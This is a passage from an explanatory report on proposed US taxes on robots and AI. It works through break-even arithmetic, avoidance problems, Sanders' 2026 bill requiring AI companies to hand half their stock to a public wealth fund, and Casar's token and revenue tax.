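| Spreading the write-off over five years | About $29,000 in present value | No | No |

The payroll figure is 7.65% of $500,000 in wages. If the firm wrote off the full price against a 21% profits tax, it would save $210,000 in tax at once. Five yearly savings of $42,000, starting immediately, are worth about $181,000 today at a discount rate of 8% a year.

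None of these taxes would stop the purchase. The firm saves $538,250 a year in wages and payroll tax, so the system pays for itself in under two years. The taxes could change the decision when the savings are closer to the system's cost. On the same assumptions, and counting each year's savings from the start of the year, a $1 million system breaks even if it replaces about 4.3 workers. Matching the payroll tax for five years raises that to 4.6, the excise raises it to 4.4, and the slower write-off raises it to 4.5.

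The models imply very different taxes on this purchase. Charged once on the price, the tax would be $10,000 to $37,000 under Costinot and Werning's range, $51,000 at Rebelo and colleagues' first-decade rate, and roughly $100,000 under Acemoglu and colleagues' automation tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' illustrative tax would be $150,000 every year. The economists are trying to correct different problems, so better data alone would not close these gaps, and Congress would have to decide what the tax is for before choosing a rate.

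Slower write-offs are the easiest of the three designs to administer, but they would largely not affect firms that rent AI. A firm that pays for AI by subscription deducts the fee each year as an ordinary cost, so it has no write-off to spread. The change would affect that firm only if its AI supplier raised prices to cover the higher cost of its own servers.

### Definition and avoidance

Rinehart uses programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run factory machines, to show why robots are hard to define. A large American distributor sells many of its products in both manual and automated versions, and low-skilled workers often use the controllers on lines where people still operate machines and check quality. Rinehart expects a significant tax to push factories towards less automated equipment without protecting the workers. The best reply is that a low rate limits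 the cost of taxing the wrong equipment, since a 3% tax on a $500 controller is only $15, but a tax that low would also do little to slow automation.

Rinehart also argues that a robot tax is redundant because companies already pay tax on profits, capital gains and often machinery. Estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues counter this fairly well, since they show that equipment and software are taxed at a much lower rate than labour even when existing taxes are included.

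Firms would also relabel what they buy to avoid the tax. Zwick points out that write-offs, which are much simpler than an automation tax, have already created an industry of consultants who reclassify parts of buildings as short-lived equipment. Under a robot excise, the same consultants would have reason to argue that a robot was something else. Congress could limit this relabeling by taxing a broad class of equipment at one rate, but it would then tax many machines that don't replace workers.

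Software is harder to classify than machinery because the same program can assist workers or replace them. A law firm might buy an AI subscription to help its paralegals and dismiss half of them a year later without changing the product. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that a law could exempt AI that assists workers, but a tax inspector could not tell from an invoice whether the exemption applied. They also consider a payroll tax on AI, which would match the lost revenue most closely, but an AI system has no salary to tax. A small tax on all business use of AI would be more practical, but because it would treat both uses alike, it would lose much of the effect Korinek and Stiglitz want, which is to steer inventors towards tools that help workers.

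A levy on lost jobs would avoid classifying software, but it would favour new companies over old ones because it misses workers whom a firm never hires. Suppose two insurers handle the same number of claims. The older one cuts its claims staff from 100 to 40 and pays the levy on 60 jobs. Its new competitor opened with 40 people and an AI system, so it pays nothing and can charge customers less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could measure automation from payroll records, purchasing audits and compulsory reports. Those would show how much AI the new insurer uses, but not how many people it would otherwise have employed. A payroll tax cut handles this problem better because it rewards both insurers for every person they employ, and nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. The government would have to raise the money elsewhere.

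A robot tax in one country might also push production abroad, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede. They propose a border adjustment, which charges imports an amount equal to the domestic tax. To apply this to an imported car, customs officers would need to know how much of the work robots had done, and the foreign manufacturer would have little reason to tell them.

AI services are easier to tax because the government can charge according to where the customer is. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect tax on digital services from the seller at checkout, so moving servers abroad would not avoid the tax. A company could escape a tax on purchased services by building its own AI, but few would find that worthwhile if the rate were low. Many of the jobs at risk in the Senate staff's forecast cannot move, because fast food counters and hospital wards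 have to be near the people they serve. The risk of relocation is greatest in manufacturing, where most of the evidence on robots comes from.

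## The bills of 2026: taxing AI companies' stock, revenue and tokens

Sanders promised the Washington Examiner a robot-tax bill in October 2025, but it had not appeared by early December 2026. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a different tax bill, S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would make large AI companies hand half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. The same day he co-sponsored the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), which would restrict employers' use of automated decisions but is not a tax.

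### How the stock tax works

S. 4825 would impose an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". It would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment such as chips, AI services or advanced robotics. The bill defines advanced robotics as machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks at least partly without direct human control. Companies that develop or make such robots would owe the tax, but a car maker that only buys them would not.

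Press reports differed widely on which companies the bill would tax. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, wrote in Fortune that it would tax OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The bill's definition is much wider, and Axios comes closer to it in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), which also lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX.

Companies would pay in newly issued shares rather than cash, and would have to issue enough for the Treasury to own 50% of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to issue 100 new shares, because issuing 50 would give the government only a third of the total. Someone who held 10 of the original shares would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%.

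Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company must also give the fund one new share for every share it later issues to investors or employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by selling shares. The fund's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion although the fund put in nothing, so the existing private shareholders lose $5 billion. They would avoid this loss if the company borrowed the money instead, so AI companies have a strong reason to pay for data centres with debt.

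The threshold also gives companies near it an odd incentive to hold down their AI sales. A company with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, while one with $201 million gives up half its stock.

Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and only that part would owe the tax. The new AI company could not share directors with a business outside AI, lend to it or own a stake in it. Axios doubts that a large technology company can separate its AI business from the rest, and compares the attempt to dividing online from offline business in 1998. Even where the AI business is clearly distinct, 90 days is very short, since corporate break-ups usually take a year or more.

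To discourage avoidance, Sanders' bill would make a company that underpaid owe 60% of its stock instead of 50%, and would still treat many companies that moved their legal home abroad as American. Businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI in a year would have to report the purchases to the tax authorities, according to his summary of the bill. The reports are meant to expose AI sellers that do not pay the tax. They would also give a later Congress some of the information it would need to tax companies that use AI.

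### The $1,000 payment

The senator's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

The fund would hold shares, and the bill bars any payout that would require selling them. Axios points out that the bill does not explain how the fund would then pay 5%. The obvious source is dividends, but private shareholders would own the other half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid 1% of their value, close to the recent average for large American companies, each person would get about $200.

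The $7 trillion is also uncertain, because it reflects share prices before any company has given up half its stock. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose government directors may put other goals ahead of profit. Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that "we're not going to lose any money" if the AI boom collapses. He is right in the narrow sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if share prices halved, the 5% payout would halve too.

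Many recipients of the payments would also bear part of the tax through their pensions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight technology companies with large AI activities make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A saver with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the index has about $20,000 in those eight. If half of that value lies in their AI businesses, the tax would cost the saver $5,000, or about five years of the promised payments. People without savings would gain from the first payment.

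Congress would still have to vote for the payments. The bill allows it to spend the 5% on cash payments, health care, education, housing or the environment, but leaves the split to later laws. Money spent on the other purposes would leave less for the payments.

### Public ownership and control

Sanders argues for the fund in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He says AI companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism and conversations without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth. He compares the fund to those of Norway and Alaska, which pay for public benefits with oil revenue. He also wants the public to be able to use its votes and an equal share of board seats to block harmful decisions.

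The argument from training data fits companies that build language models fairly well but fits chip makers and robot makers poorly, and the bill would take half of those companies too. If the companies did take writers' and musicians' work, the natural remedy is to pay the writers and musicians. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also rejects the comparison with oil. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports DeHaven's point that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources their governments already owned or controlled.

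DeHaven's main objection is that a government cannot neutrally regulate companies it owns. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and it can sue or subsidise them. As an owner, it would also profit when they did well. This is a particular problem for Sanders, who wants the power to slow AI down, because voters would have a reason to oppose a slowdown once every household received a payment that depended on AI companies' value.

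The bill includes rules meant to limit the government's influence over the fund. A seven-member commission would manage it, with no more than four members from one party. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and they would have to sell any AI shares and publish their votes. Sanders' office says the president would choose them from "bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, the lists would come from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so one party could draw up every list. The two leaders would consult the minority's senior committee members on five of the seven seats.

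The commission would appoint directors to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when the government's directors at every company have the same goals. The companies might not accept the stock transfer, and the Congressional Research Service expects that they or their shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional.

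Some AI executives accept a smaller version of Sanders' proposal. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June, but the two remained far apart on the size of the public's stake, according to the Associated Press. President Trump has also mused about government stakes in AI companies. Sanders dismissed such ideas as an attempt to "buy off the public" with perhaps 5%.

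### Why the stock tax is not a robot tax

In 2025, Sanders' staff proposed taxing large corporations' AI and automation and giving the money to workers harmed by them. S. 4825 would tax the companies that make the technology, and their sales would determine whether they owe it. A bank that bought AI and dismissed 1,000 clerks would owe nothing, and each clerk would receive the same payment as the bank's chief executive.

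The bill would also do little to change whether employers choose workers or machines. An AI company above the threshold gives up half its stock whether its customers replace a thousand people or none, so the tax gives it no direct reason to raise its prices. Most of the economists' arguments for a robot tax depend on making automation more expensive, so they do not support S. 4825. The commission could try to slow automation through its board seats, but the bill does not instruct it to.

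The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee. As of August 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed no further action and no sponsor besides Sanders.

### The House bill on tokens and revenue

Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed something much closer to a robot tax. He introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August and announced it the next day. It is a token tax combined with a revenue tax, where tokens are the small units of text or data that AI models process. Each year a company that develops large AI models or sells access to them would owe

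*T* = the larger of 0.02 × *V* and 0.03 × *R*,

where *V* is the market value of the tokens it processes and *R* is its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with affiliated companies.

A company might have $10 billion in AI revenue but also serve many people free, so that its tokens would be worth $12 billion at market prices. The revenue calculation gives $300 million and the token calculation $240 million, so the company would owe the higher amount, $300 million. The token calculation determines the tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If the company gave away enough to bring its tokens' value to $20 billion, it would owe $400 million. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher amount stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

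The formula uses the value of tokens, which avoids a flat charge per token that could far exceed the token's price and would weigh far more heavily on cheap models than on expensive ones. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, a tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 to that $10 bill.

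Casar's rates of 2% and 3% apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase when it is higher. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* identifies the unemployment measure as U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed. Because the rates depend on unemployment, the government doesn't have to prove that AI eliminated any particular job, but unemployment caused by a banking crisis would raise the tax just as much as unemployment caused by AI.

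One provision again requires proof of why jobs disappeared. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no seller to tax. In that case, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

Casar's office says the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job, but at the starting rates it would cancel only a small part. A firm that replaced ten workers earning $50,000 each with AI services costing $200,000 a year would save $38,250 a year in employer payroll tax. If the AI company passed on the whole 3% tax, the firm would pay $6,000 more, about a sixth of that saving. The rate would have to reach 19% to cancel the payroll tax saving.

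The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the agency that employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. It would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to hire people for work in areas such as child care, elder care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid leave. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of jobs. That is too optimistic, because companies would owe the tax even on sales of AI that merely helps people work, and those sales could be enormous.

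Casar had answered two other objections in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), a May article for The American Prospect. He regards slower adoption as "a feature as much as a bug" because it delays layoffs and gives workers time to adapt. He answered the objection that the tax would help China by saying he was not interested in a race in which workers in both countries lose. That reply leaves open how much the tax would cost American companies.

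Sanders is not among the backers that Casar's office listed, and he did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the proposals. As a senator he could not co-sponsor a House bill, so his absence from the list is not evidence that he opposes it. In September he and Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

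### Gates returns to the argument

Gates renewed his call for a tax in August 2026, this time on AI tokens as well as robots. In *Bill Gates wants to tax robots*, Pringle (2026) quotes him complaining that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually write off a robot immediately. Of these two tax rules, only the payroll tax favours the robot. Gates wants the tax to slow the replacement of workers "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

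He has also changed his answer to critics who call the tax inefficient. He now argues that they overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a country made rich by AI can afford some waste to keep people employed. This is a better reply than his 2017 one because it accepts the economists' point that the tax would reduce output, but disputes how much that matters. He still wants to spare beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but does not explain how a tax collector would recognise them.

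Gates does not expect a tax to be enough. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, he suggested reserving some work for people, such as childcare and jury service, and thought an extreme version of this might initially protect 40% of jobs. He said the tax reform he has in mind would be larger than any in his lifetime.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the idea within days. *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he is comfortable with higher taxes on the very rich but expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, because productive companies expand and hire. He accepted that AI will disrupt many jobs and that the affected workers will need support. He did not address Bessen's condition that demand must grow enough, and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if governments taxed AI use.

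Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested, against his company's interest, that the government could take 3% of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it, Osmonbekov reported. He called this a "reasonable solution to the problem". Casar's tax on revenue would start at the same rate, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about whether they support the bills. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use.

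Tax experts Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warned that a tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still raise too little to help much with the national debt. Leddy reported in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that they would rather tax income from capital more heavily in general. This would tax the gains from AI without anyone having to define AI, but it would not discourage companies from replacing workers.

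### Other plans, and the new Congress

Several Democratic senators have their own plans. Ron Wyden of Oregon would tax the receipts of data-centre operators, end immediate write-offs for data centres, and prioritize people harmed by AI when spending the money. Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use and invest the proceeds in workers. Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned an excise tax on AI companies' revenue to help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Mark Kelly of Arizona would tax technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

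Since the November midterms, Sanders has focused on safety. In a Senate speech on 1 December, he called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January, according to Gioino (2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

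Both tax bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The change of majority helps Wyden more than Sanders on taxes. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills, and would normally become its chair. Any tax would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
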